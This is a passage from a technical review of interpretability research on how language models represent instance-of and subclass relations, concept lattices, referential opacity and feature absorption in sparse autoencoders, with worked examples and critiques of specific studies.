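*Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the two relations using models' answers instead of their vectors. The study used 783 classes from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, with 20 sampled individuals for each. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, filled in the blank in prompts about individuals ("Lionel Messi is a ...") and about classes ("Person is a ..."). The test sets contained 8,789 questions about an individual's type and 701 about a class's superclass.

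Which relation seemed easier depended on the prompt. For the smaller BERT model that ignores capital letters, the first answer was right for 21.2% of the type questions and 15.1% of the subclass questions when the prompts were ordinary phrases. When Wu and colleagues replaced the connecting words with vectors trained on ten examples, the figures were 24.8% and 37.9%. The order reversed in the same way for all four BERT models. (A baseline that preferred the most common answers in the training examples was right 15.4% and 8.1% of the time.)

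They also gave multiple-choice questions with 20 options to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. It got 70.2% of the type questions right and 83.6% of the subclass questions. This is the opposite of what Boleda and colleagues found, but the gap may not be due to the relations themselves. Answering a type question takes information about a particular person or place, and many of those in DBpedia are obscure, while a subclass question takes only the meaning of a common noun.

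Wu and colleagues then tested whether models apply two rules: a member of a class also belongs to that class's superclasses, and the subclass relation is transitive.

The study replaced real names with letters to keep GPT-3.5 from recalling the conclusion. For example, a question might state that X is a person and ask for a broader type of X. The table gives the accuracy for each rule, broken down by how the model could learn the fact about the broader class. The prompt always stated the other premise.

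| Fact about the broader class | Individual to broader class | Class to broader class |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Not in the prompt, but the model knew it | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Not in the prompt, and the model didn't know it | 19.0% | 20.8% |

The middle row is the most informative, because in the top row the model could copy the answer from the prompt. But a model given "X is a person" can answer "animal" by recalling a broader term for "person", without representing whether X is an individual or a class. The same shortcut works for both rules, which may be why the two columns are so close. The shortcut would fail on a chain with two instance-of links, like the one from Fido to dog to species. Wu and colleagues tested only valid rules, so their results can't distinguish a model that tracks both relations from one that always gives a broader term.

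### Latents for known entities

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for individuals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied names of basketball players, films, cities and songs in Gemma 2 (the versions with two and nine billion parameters), and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they scored each latent by its activity at the last token of the name:

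separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

In the smaller Gemma model, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. To find the most general latents, Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types and kept those ranked highest. The resulting "known" latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" latent is active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men".

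Interventions show that the model can use these latents. Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. With the "unknown" direction added, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all questions about unknown entities, far more than it did without the intervention. With the "known" direction added, it refused slightly less often than without the intervention, and it invented facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name also reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the attention heads that move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt.

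However, the latents seem to mark whether the model recognises a name, not which class the named thing belongs to. A latent active on every player, famous or not, would have a separation score of zero, so this method would miss it. Choosing latents that work across all four types also favours those that respond regardless of type. Ferrando and colleagues found more specialised latents in earlier layers, but these separated known from unknown names less well. Even a latent active only on known players would need a further test, such as whether editing it makes the model treat a player as a singer.

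Recognition of names is another possible confound for a test of instance-of. Ferrando and colleagues excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, so their "known" latent is active on many famous names and little else. A probe that compares famous individuals with ordinary class nouns could rely on this latent instead of the instance-of relation.

### Recent studies that come close

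No probing study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare instance-of directly with the subclass relation. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) covers six relations in three kinds of language model, with more than 6.8 million examples, but it leaves out instance-of. Its relations are the two directions of subclass, the two directions of part-of, synonymy and antonymy. Diera and Scherp didn't include instance-of among their labels either. Sakata and colleagues' hierarchy of people contains both instance-of and subclass, but people's names differ in form from the names of professions, so any difference between the two relations in their results could come from the form of the names.

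Generic sentences, such as "bears hibernate", make a claim about a kind without saying that it holds for every member. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) told models that bears, all bears or some bears have an invented property, then asked whether a particular bear has it. Of the ten models they tested, all of which take both images and text, two passed the preliminary tests. Like children and adults in an earlier experiment, these two extended the property most readily from "all bears", less from "bears", and least from "some bears".

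Padmanabhan and colleagues also examined the models' vectors for the premises alone. The three types of premise occupied different regions, and "every bear" fell near "all bears" despite the different wording. This suggests that the models represent how widely a statement applies. But the premises all concern groups of bears, and the individual appears only in the question, so these vectors don't show how the models distinguish one bear from the kind.

 

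*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) uses invented classes to test instance-of and subclass in separate tasks. In one, a model has to infer from Michael's properties that he is a "shumple". In the other, it has to infer from several examples that all "dalpists" are "rompuses". The tasks also differ in the kind of evidence they give. The individuals have ordinary first names while the classes have made-up nouns, so a model can again tell individuals from classes by the form of the word.

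### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare individuals and subclasses of the same class, with names of the same form. For example, Seabiscuit was a racehorse (Seabiscuit ∈ horse) and Clydesdale is a breed (Clydesdale ⊂ horse), but both names are single capitalised words. Similarly, the Enola Gay was a single bomber and the Boeing 747 is a type of aircraft with many instances. The two sets of names should also match in number of tokens, in frequency in text, and in how accurately the language model recalls facts about what they name.

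The false pairs should use a wrong class of a similar kind, such as Seabiscuit and dog. One probe would learn to separate true from false pairs for individuals, and another would do the same for subclasses, with some classes held out for testing. If the probes receive the two vectors separately, they need a way to compare them. Cao and colleagues discuss one from research on knowledge graphs, a bilinear score:

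score(x, c) = xᵀWc

The matrix W weights the products of entries from the two vectors, so the score can depend on how the vectors relate to each other. A linear probe can be enough if both names appear in one sentence, because the model's layers may already have compared them.

The next step is to test each probe on the other relation. If the probe trained on Seabiscuit and other individuals works just as well on Clydesdale and other subclasses, and the reverse is also true, both probes probably rely on something the relations share, such as a link to a broader term. If each probe works much better on its own relation, the model may encode the two relations differently. To support this conclusion, the drop in performance has to be larger than when, for example, an instance-of probe trained on animals is tested on aircraft, because probes often do worse on new material.

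Labels from Wikidata would need checking by hand because its instance-of and subclass-of relations contain errors. Some items legitimately have both relations. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of hydrogen, which Wikidata lists as an instance of chemical element and a subclass of energetic material. Such items could be useful because the word is the same in both pairs, so its form can't reveal the relation, although the broader class could.

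Even well-matched real names occur in different contexts, since newspapers report a racehorse's victories and farming books describe a breed. Invented names would avoid this problem. One text could introduce Tovell as a horse that won a race, and another as a breed developed for heavy work. Both would end with the same sentence, such as "I read about Tovell yesterday", and the probe would use the activations at that last mention. The test texts should use new names and descriptions, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting a word like "breed" earlier in the text.

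An intervention could then test whether the model uses the distinction between individuals and classes. Given a text stating that Tovell is one particular horse, a model should answer no when asked whether a farmer could own two Tovells. If editing the activations to represent Tovell as a breed changes the answer to yes, but the model still classifies Tovell as a horse, it must be using more than a link from "Tovell" to the broader term "horse".

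## Studies of attributes and members: intension and extension

Park and colleagues built the vector for a class from the words for its members. One could also start from attributes and describe a bird as something that has feathers and lays eggs. Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, does both at once. It takes a table of objects and attributes and works out which sets of objects and sets of attributes determine each other. Here is a small example:

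| | Has feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Has fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Penguin | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bat | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dog | no | no | no | yes |

The method uses two maps, both written with a prime. If A is a set of animals, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them have. If B is a set of attributes, B′ is the set of animals that have all of them. For example:

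{robin, penguin}′ = {has feathers, lays eggs}

{has feathers, lays eggs}′ = {robin, penguin}

In a table of animals and their attributes, a formal concept is a set of animals paired with a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those that all the animals share and the animals are exactly those that have all the attributes. The set of animals is the concept's extent, and the set of attributes is its intent. These serve as its extension and intension, but only relative to the animals and attributes in the table.

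Some sets of animals are not the extent of any concept. The penguin's attributes are having feathers and laying eggs, and the robin has both, so applying the two maps in turn takes {penguin} to {robin, penguin}. Applying both maps to a set of animals A gives its closure, written A″, which adds every animal that has all the attributes A's members share. Sets of attributes also have closures. The closure of {has feathers} is {has feathers, lays eggs}, because every feathered animal in the table lays eggs. Extents and intents are the sets that closure leaves unchanged, and this table has seven extent-intent pairs.

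One concept is below another if its extent is contained in the other's extent or, equivalently, if its intent contains the other's intent. The concept with the extent {robin} has the intent {has feathers, lays eggs, flies}, so it is below the bird concept by both criteria.

The meet of two concepts is the broadest concept below both, and the join is the narrowest concept above both. For example, the meet of the birds {robin, penguin} and the fliers {robin, bat} has the extent {robin} and the attributes of both concepts. Their join has only the attributes they share. They share none, so its extent is all four animals, including the dog, which is neither a bird nor a flier. The meet of the birds and the furry animals has an empty extent. Every pair of concepts has a meet and a join, so the ordering is a lattice, and this is true of any such table, even one filled in at random.

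### Filling in the table from BERT

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, used BERT to fill in tables of this kind. They gave it sentences with blanks, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". With "robin" in the first blank, BERT's probabilities for "fly", "swim" and other verbs in the second give one row of the table. They combined the results from three such sentences, rescaled the log probabilities to between 0 and 1, and counted an attribute as present if its score exceeded a threshold.

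Xiong and Staab compared the results with three reference tables, which paired regions with official languages, animals with 25 behaviours, and diseases with symptoms. One test was to decide which concepts an object belongs to. The standard-sized BERT had F-scores of up to 0.70 for regions and 0.64 for animals, while a baseline that compared BERT's vectors for the object and the attribute scored 0.21 and 0.27. BERT did very badly on diseases, but BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, reached 0.61. They suggest that a model learns these pairings well only if they are common in its training text.

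The method can also find concepts that have no common name. For example, it found the set of regions where both German and French are official languages, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. A probe trained on WordNet's classes would have no label for this set.

Xiong and Staab also argue that learning to fill in missing words amounts to learning the table. Their proof assumes that each training sentence pairs an object with an attribute it really has, so that counting the pairs recovers the table. Real text also contains sentences like "penguins can't fly", which a simple count would treat as evidence that penguins fly. They acknowledge that real data is noisier than they assume. Their method reads BERT's predictions, so it can't show how BERT represents concepts internally.

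### Attributes as half-spaces

In later work, Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, looks for the table in a model's activations. The vector v(g) for an object g is an average of last-layer activations over the tokens of its name and its synonyms. For "German shepherd", the synonyms include "alsatian". Each attribute m has a direction d(m) and a threshold τ(m), and the object has the attribute if

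v(g) · d(m) ≥ τ(m)

This rule divides the space along a flat boundary, and the objects with the attribute lie in the half-space on one side. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. This account extends the linear representation hypothesis from single attributes to combinations of them.

For the attribute "has feathers", Xiong uses linear discriminant analysis to find a direction that separates the vectors of objects with feathers from those of objects without them. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average positions along that direction. If the attributes' directions are linearly independent, a single shift of all the vectors moves every threshold to zero. A positive value along an attribute's direction then means that the object has that attribute.

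Xiong proves that these half-spaces produce a concept lattice, but notes in the proof that this is a standard result once the thresholds have produced a yes-or-no table. Random directions would also produce a lattice, just as almost any small set of vectors forms a simplex. Evidence about language models therefore has to come from checking whether the table is correct and whether its ordering agrees with WordNet.

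### Scoring one concept as part of another

Activations rarely give clean yes-or-no answers, so Xiong uses a graded score for the ordering. Each concept C has a profile π(C), which lists its value along every attribute direction, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. The score for A as a subclass of B is

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(π(B, m)) · σ(π(A, m)) / Σ φ(π(B, m))

The sums run over the attributes m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts A's value for each attribute into a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which A has that attribute. The function φ(x) = log(1 + e^x) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. The score is thus a weighted average of how well A satisfies B's attributes.

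Suppose there are three attributes, feathers, flies and fur. Bird has the values (2, 1, −2), with a lower value for flying because some birds can't fly, and sparrow has (2, 2, −2). Scaled to length 1, these become (0.67, 0.33, −0.67) and (0.58, 0.58, −0.58). For sparrow in bird, the weights come from bird and the degrees from sparrow:

(1.08 × 0.64 + 0.87 × 0.64 + 0.41 × 0.36) / (1.08 + 0.87 + 0.41) = 0.59

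For bird in sparrow, they swap roles:

(1.02 × 0.66 + 1.02 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.34) / (1.02 + 1.02 + 0.45) = 0.57

The score correctly places sparrow below bird, but only by 0.02. The score for including bird in bird is 0.58, which is lower than the score for sparrow in bird, even though a class includes itself completely.

The direction of the ordering depends on surprisingly little information. Xiong's datasets have between 60 and 184 attributes. In a profile of length 1 with 100 attributes, a typical value is only about 0.1 above or below zero. Over such a short range, σ and φ are almost straight lines, and with n attributes the score is roughly

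Inclusion(A in B) ≈ ½ + [S(A) + 0.72 · cos(A, B)] / 4n

Here S(A) is the sum of the values in A's profile, and cos(A, B) is the cosine between the two profiles. The cosine is the same in both directions, so the order depends almost entirely on which concept has the larger sum. In the example, the sums are 0.58 for sparrow and 0.33 for bird. The formula predicts a gap of 0.02, which is what we found.

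This is close to the shortcut a linear probe could take by combining relatedness with generality. The sum has some justification here, since a narrower concept should have more attributes. But the sum doesn't depend on which attributes the concept has, so the score could also place robin under fish.

### Results on five parts of WordNet

Xiong tested the method on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition, with between 1,009 and 7,704 objects in each domain. The objects are mostly classes, such as German shepherd, so an extent in this study is a set of narrower classes rather than individual dogs. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o propose attributes for each domain and label every object with them.

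The table gives F-scores as percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. For the subclass relation, the numbers in brackets are from a simpler baseline that uses averages of the vectors.

| Domain | Attributes: Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Subclass: Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 77.1 (66.7) | 75.1 (63.4) | 72.1 (64.9) |
| Plants | 82.4 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 70.4 (63.8) | 71.4 (60.9) | 57.1 (60.5) |
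| Foods | 80.1 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 75.4 (55.7) | 75.6 (50.6) | 62.0 (54.8) |
| Events | 71.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 68.3 (59.1) | 65.6 (55.6) | 61.8 (55.0) |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 69.6 (56.8) | 66.4 (53.4) | 61.1 (52.6) |

Random directions scored 45 to 50 on attributes, so the fitted directions are much better than chance. They do worse on events and cognition, and Xiong suggests this may be because abstract attributes depend more on the situation. The difference is less clear for the subclass relation, where Llama's scores for plants and cognition are almost the same. For Mistral on plants, the method scored 57.1 and the simple baseline scored 60.5, which contradicts Xiong's statement that the method beats the baselines in every domain.

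Xiong compared Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did slightly better on the physical domains and much better on the abstract ones. Few other results on internal representations cover models with more than 14 billion parameters.

It is harder to say what the attribute directions detect. Nearly everything with feathers is a bird, so a direction that recognised birds would also get "has feathers" right. For "flies", exceptions such as penguins and bats are the informative cases. A direction that classified all birds as fliers and all mammals as non-fliers could get most of these exceptions wrong and still have a high F-score, because most birds fly and most mammals don't. Xiong reports averages over attributes, not results for these exceptions.

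The labels also limit what we can conclude. Xiong treats GPT-4o's table, which has about 734,000 entries for animals, as the truth. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes how people often disagree about what a concept covers and what defines it, so there may be no single correct table. The directions also come from GPT-4o's labels, so if GPT-4o gives sparrows most of the attributes it gives birds, the subclass scores partly reflect that overlap. One could check how much the model's activations add by predicting WordNet's subclass relation from GPT-4o's labels alone.

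All of these studies test whether the structure can be read from the model. Xiong suggests that one could steer a model towards the meet of two attributes, but doesn't try it.

### Meets that aren't meets

Xiong's theory defines the meet of two concepts as the region that satisfies all the attributes of both. To calculate the meet's profile, however, Xiong takes the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, and for a join, the larger. These two rules seem to be reversed.

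Suppose that, for the attributes feathers, flies and fur again, birds have the profile (2, 0, −2) and fliers have (0, 2, 0), where 0 marks an attribute that a concept leaves open. Their meet, birds that fly, should have high values for both feathers and flying. The maximum of the two profiles, (2, 2, 0), keeps both high values, but the minimum, (0, 0, −2), loses them. The minimum would be right for combining degrees of membership. A robin's membership in "birds that fly" can't exceed its membership in "birds" or in "fliers", so one can take the smaller of the two. Taking the minimum of the attributes keeps only what the concepts have in common, which is how formal concept analysis defines the intent of a join.

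Some of the words that Xiong's method ranks highest are still sensible. For dog and wolf, the join gives "predator", "animal" and "canine". But the meet of horse and zebra gives "horse", "pony", "stallion", "mare" and "foal". A pony is not a zebra, and no animal is fully both a horse and a zebra, so the correct meet is the concept with an empty extent, as it was for the birds and the furry animals in our table. The meet of eagle and falcon includes "kestrel", which is a falcon but not an eagle. The top answers seem to be words associated with the two inputs, often narrower ones, whether or not they fall under both. Some joins fail too, such as that of horse and zebra, which includes "stallion" even though it is narrower than horse.

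Xiong also scored the method on 200 pairs of concepts per domain, each with a shared ancestor and a shared descendant in WordNet, and found that it ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did. This test may involve few real intersections. Xiong's 7,342 animals have 7,473 hypernym links, only 132 more than a tree would have, so two classes rarely overlap unless one contains the other. Many of the pairs were probably like animal and bird, where the join is the broader class and the meet is the narrower one. The paper also describes the correct meet as the lowest shared descendant, when it should be the highest. Under that description, the correct meet of animal and bird would be something like "house sparrow" instead of "bird".

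### Attributes with the same members

Xiong criticises Park and colleagues for defining concepts only by their extensions, and presents half-spaces as an intensional alternative. But a list of objects determines each half-space. GPT-4o divides the animals into those with an attribute and those without, and the formulas for the direction and the threshold use no other information about the attribute.

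In our table, "has feathers" and "lays eggs" apply to the same two animals, so they would have identical directions and thresholds. The same would be true of having a heart and having a kidney if every creature with one had the other. A model might represent the two attributes differently, but this method couldn't detect the difference. Adding a platypus, which lays eggs and has fur, would separate "lays eggs" from "has feathers", but only because the two would then have different members. The study therefore tests whether the extensions of attributes fit together with those of classes, but not intension in the full sense, as content that can differ even when the members are the same.

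To test that, one could tell a model that a "tarn" is any animal with a striped tail, and that on a certain island the animals with striped tails are exactly the ones with blue tongues, so the two attributes have the same members. If a new animal arrived with a striped tail and a red tongue, the model should call it a tarn. A second text could define a tarn by its blue tongue instead and keep everything else the same. The model should then say that the new animal isn't a tarn. A probe could try to distinguish the two texts from the activations at a later mention of "tarn". If the model uses those activations, swapping them between the texts should change its answer.

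### Same referent, different meaning

Another way to hold extension fixed is to use two expressions for the same individual. "The author of *Nicomachean Ethics*" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" both refer to Aristotle but differ in meaning, as *Frege on the reference of sentences* (2024) points out. In many sentences, one can replace the other without affecting whether the sentence is true, but this can fail after verbs like "believes". Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is one, if she doesn't know they are the same person. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque. Frege raised the problem in 1892 and Quine brought it into modern discussion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem*.

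Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether GPT-2 XL and BERT-large represent this difference. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in how they referred to something. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" aren't, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first. They used only names that the model could match to the description, so ignorance of the facts wouldn't explain a failure.

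A probe that compared the vectors of the two sentences was right every time, but it could succeed just by recognising verbs like "wants". The next test therefore used sentences that joined two clauses, one with each kind of verb, and changed the name in only one. For example, "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is equivalent to the version with "the official language of Laos", but not to the version with "the first person in space". Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, where chance is 50%. When the vectors were compared without a probe, those of equivalent sentences were not significantly more similar than those of non-equivalent ones.

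This result is weak evidence that the models lacked the distinction. The probe received only one vector per sentence, and that vector had to encode which clause contained the change and which verb governed it. A model could store this information in the vectors for individual words without combining it in a single vector. Wu and colleagues also found that further training with labelled meanings may let language models learn the distinction.

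Another of their experiments suggests why context matters. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on an artificial logical language and used a probe to decide whether two new sentences had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time when each symbol had a fixed value, but only 79.9% when certain negations changed the value of symbols elsewhere in the sentence. Opaque contexts are similar, since how much a name contributes to the truth of a sentence depends on the words around it.

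No later study seems to have repeated the opacity probe on a modern model. Recent work on internal representations mostly examines the opposite question, whether a model represents two expressions as referring to the same thing. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, for example, a score for how well Llama 2 7B grouped varied mentions of the same entity rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8. The score was lower when the names looked very different, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. To handle Lois Lane's beliefs, a model must not only link Superman's two names in this way but also keep them distinct.

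*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) makes a similar comparison for classes. The study gave three small models descriptions of 200 kinds of object without naming them, and compared the resulting activations with those for the names. Such a description is a rough intension, since it lists attributes rather than members. In all three models, the activations for a description were closer to those for the right name than expected by chance. Copying the description's activations into a prompt without a description also made the right name more likely. The effect was clearest when the copy included all of the description's tokens, which is almost the same as supplying the description, and weak when it included only one position halfway through the network. The models can get from attributes to a name, but the test doesn't show that they distinguish two descriptions that fit the same objects.

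Behavioural studies have tested opacity and related distinctions more directly. "Lois wants to meet the best-paid reporter in town" can mean that she wants to meet whoever earns the most, or that she wants to meet a particular person who happens to be that reporter, which philosophers call the *de re* reading. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) found that the models of the time couldn't resolve such ambiguities reliably and had particular trouble with *de re* readings. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) gives examples of models drawing wrong inferences about what people know and believe. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result is a good guide to current systems.

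Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) test reference and meaning as separate tasks in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. They gave models a description of six people and their relationships, followed by phrases such as "the friend of the parent of Amber". In the extensional task, the model had to name the person. In the intensional task, it had to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Two phrases can refer to the same person but have different formulas.

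Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 95.0% on the intensional task and 79.8% on the extensional one. The 32 people in the study did better on the extensional task, with 82.8% compared to 71.1% on the intensional one. The people saw only the shortest phrases, while the models' averages include longer ones, but Evelo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people and models on the shortest phrases alone.

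Writing the formula also takes less work than finding the person. To write the formula in English, a model only has to rearrange the words and add brackets, whereas finding the person takes a separate lookup for each relationship. Evelo and colleagues made copying harder by replacing names and relationships with arbitrary letters, and the models still did better on formulas. Even then, a model only has to translate each symbol to write the formula, but must follow a chain from person to person to find the referent. In models not trained to reason step by step, the gap widened as the phrases got longer, which fits the idea that the extra lookups make the second task harder. A high score on formulas shows that a model can write out how a phrase picks out its referent, but not that it would use the difference between two such phrases when deciding what Lois Lane believes.

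## Sparse features and class hierarchies

The probes, linear maps and half-spaces described so far start from classes or attributes that a researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without being given any classes or attributes, so a latent that was active on every animal and on nothing else would be good evidence that the model itself distinguishes animals from other things. In practice, latents that seem to represent a class tend to be inactive on some of its members because of the way SAEs are trained.

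Let a be an activation vector. An encoder turns it into a list f with one number per latent, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of a:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either inactive or active to some positive degree. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

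loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by the constant λ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K most active latents for each token, or K per token on average. Either way, the goal is to rebuild each activation accurately from as few latents as possible.

Sparsity conflicts with a hierarchy of classes. Every dog is an animal, so a dictionary that mirrored the taxonomy would need at least two active latents to represent a dog, and more if it also had latents for mammals and carnivores.

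### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a latent for punctuation marks might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent for punctuation remains, although the decoder directions of the new latents share a component. Splitting is fairly easy to notice and undo. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Combining the two gives a detector for both.

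Chanin and colleagues also identified a less visible problem called feature absorption. The general latent remains, but it fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because more specific latents activate instead.

To see why this happens, suppose that every animal adds a vector A to a model's activations, and that a dog also adds a vector D. Both vectors have length 1 and they are at right angles, as in Park and colleagues' account of how a narrower class refines a broader one. An SAE has two latents for them, and it could set them up in two ways:

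| | Animal latent: encoder | Decoder | Dog latent: encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A | A | D | D |
| Absorbed | A − D | A | D | A + D |

For an animal that isn't a dog, the activation is A. In both versions the animal latent has the value 1, the dog latent has the value 0, and the reconstruction is A. For a dog, the activation is A + D. In the separate version both latents have the value 1, and their decoder directions add up to A + D. In the absorbed version the values are

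animal latent: (A − D) · (A + D) = 1 − 1 = 0

dog latent: D · (A + D) = 1

The dog latent's decoder direction is A + D, so the reconstruction is again perfect, but with one active latent instead of two. The dog latent now includes the animal direction, and the animal latent does not activate on dogs.

Suppose that 5% of the inputs are dogs and 20% are other animals. The average activity is 2(0.05) + 0.20 = 0.30 for the separate version and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 for the absorbed one, so training favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The average activity is

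p(dog) · (2 − δ) + p(other animals)

which falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. Their proof allows the decoder direction A + D to be longer than the others. Many SAEs require every decoder direction to have length 1, and the dog latent must then reach a value of √2, or about 1.41. The average activity is still only 0.27, so the incentive is weaker but doesn't disappear.

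The same thing happened when Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these probabilities. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When the second feature occurred only when the first did, the SAE learned the absorbed version for those two and still learned one latent for each of the others.

Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent stayed weakly active on the specific cases, with a value of 0.22 instead of 1, which let the SAE correct the strength of the general direction. Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 whenever both were present.

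Training an SAE for sparsity therefore favors absorption because of the subclass relation itself. If a model represents dogs as animals, its activations for dogs should always contain an animal component, and an SAE can represent them more sparsely by merging the dog and animal components. This absorption could not occur if the model represented dogs without an animal component.

### A silent latent and a model that still has the information

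Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in real models because the right answer is always known. The word "short" always starts with "s", just as a dog is always an animal. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and examined the activations at the word itself. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models.

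In one sparse autoencoder (SAE), a latent for words that start with "s" identified them fairly well, with an F-score of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with s", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But the second latent was about five times as active on "short" as the first was on other words, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction as the first did on those words.

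They then switched off each latent in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. For "short", switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with s" direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the "starts with s" information to answer, but the SAE had stored it in the "short" latent instead of the "starts with s" latent.

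Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it includes a case only if the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. Their method also can't detect absorption in Gemma's later layers, where attention has already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt and edits at the word no longer affect the output.

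An inactive class latent is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the class. If a latent for baseball players is active on hundreds of names but not on "Babe Ruth", he may be famous enough to have his own latent that includes the baseball-player direction. Researchers often interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts won't show which members it misses. Switching off the general latent to test whether the model needs it could also mislead, because the class direction would remain for every member that has its own latent.

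Checking for this requires a second method. One can train a linear probe for the class and test whether it classifies Babe Ruth as a member. If it does, one can look for the probe's direction in the latents that are active on his name, and repeat the experiment on "short" with those latents. Absorption might also help to find subclasses. In the absorbed version above, the animal latent's encoder contains −D and the dog latent's decoder contains A. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for such mismatches between encoders and decoders to recover a hierarchy, but caution that the two may also differ for other reasons.

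### Interventions on latents for hypernymy

Diera and Scherp, whose linear probes distinguished hypernym pairs from other word pairs, also tried to find the latents responsible for this distinction. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for the same three models. For each relation, they trained a probe on the latents and selected those with the largest absolute weights. They kept 256 latents for Llama 3.1 8B and 296 for each of the smaller models, less than 1% of the dictionary in each case.

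They inserted a relation's latents into random word pairs and measured how much more often the probe predicted that relation (the flip rate). They also set the latents to zero in pairs that did have the relation and measured how often the probe stopped predicting the correct label (the drop rate). The table gives the flip rate, then the drop rate, at the layer with the largest effect.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
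|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.25, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.14 | 0.75, 0.41 |

The effects in Llama are large, and randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect. But the probe that scored the edits is the one that selected the latents. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so editing the latents changes it by

change in score = Σ w(i) · change in f(i)

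where w(i) is the probe's weight for latent i. Latents with large weights will move the score a lot, and random latents, which mostly have small weights, will not. The result confirms that a small part of the dictionary accounts for much of the probe's decision. It doesn't tell us whether Llama would complete "a robin is a" differently, because the edited activations never went back into the model. Diera and Scherp say as much, and limit their claims to the probe.

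The flip rate is also easier to raise than it sounds, because Diera and Scherp removed "random" from the possible labels for this test. The probe therefore had to assign each random pair to one of the four relations even before the edit. A flip means that the probe switched from another relation to hypernymy. With "random" as an option, the probe might still have labeled the pair random after the edit.

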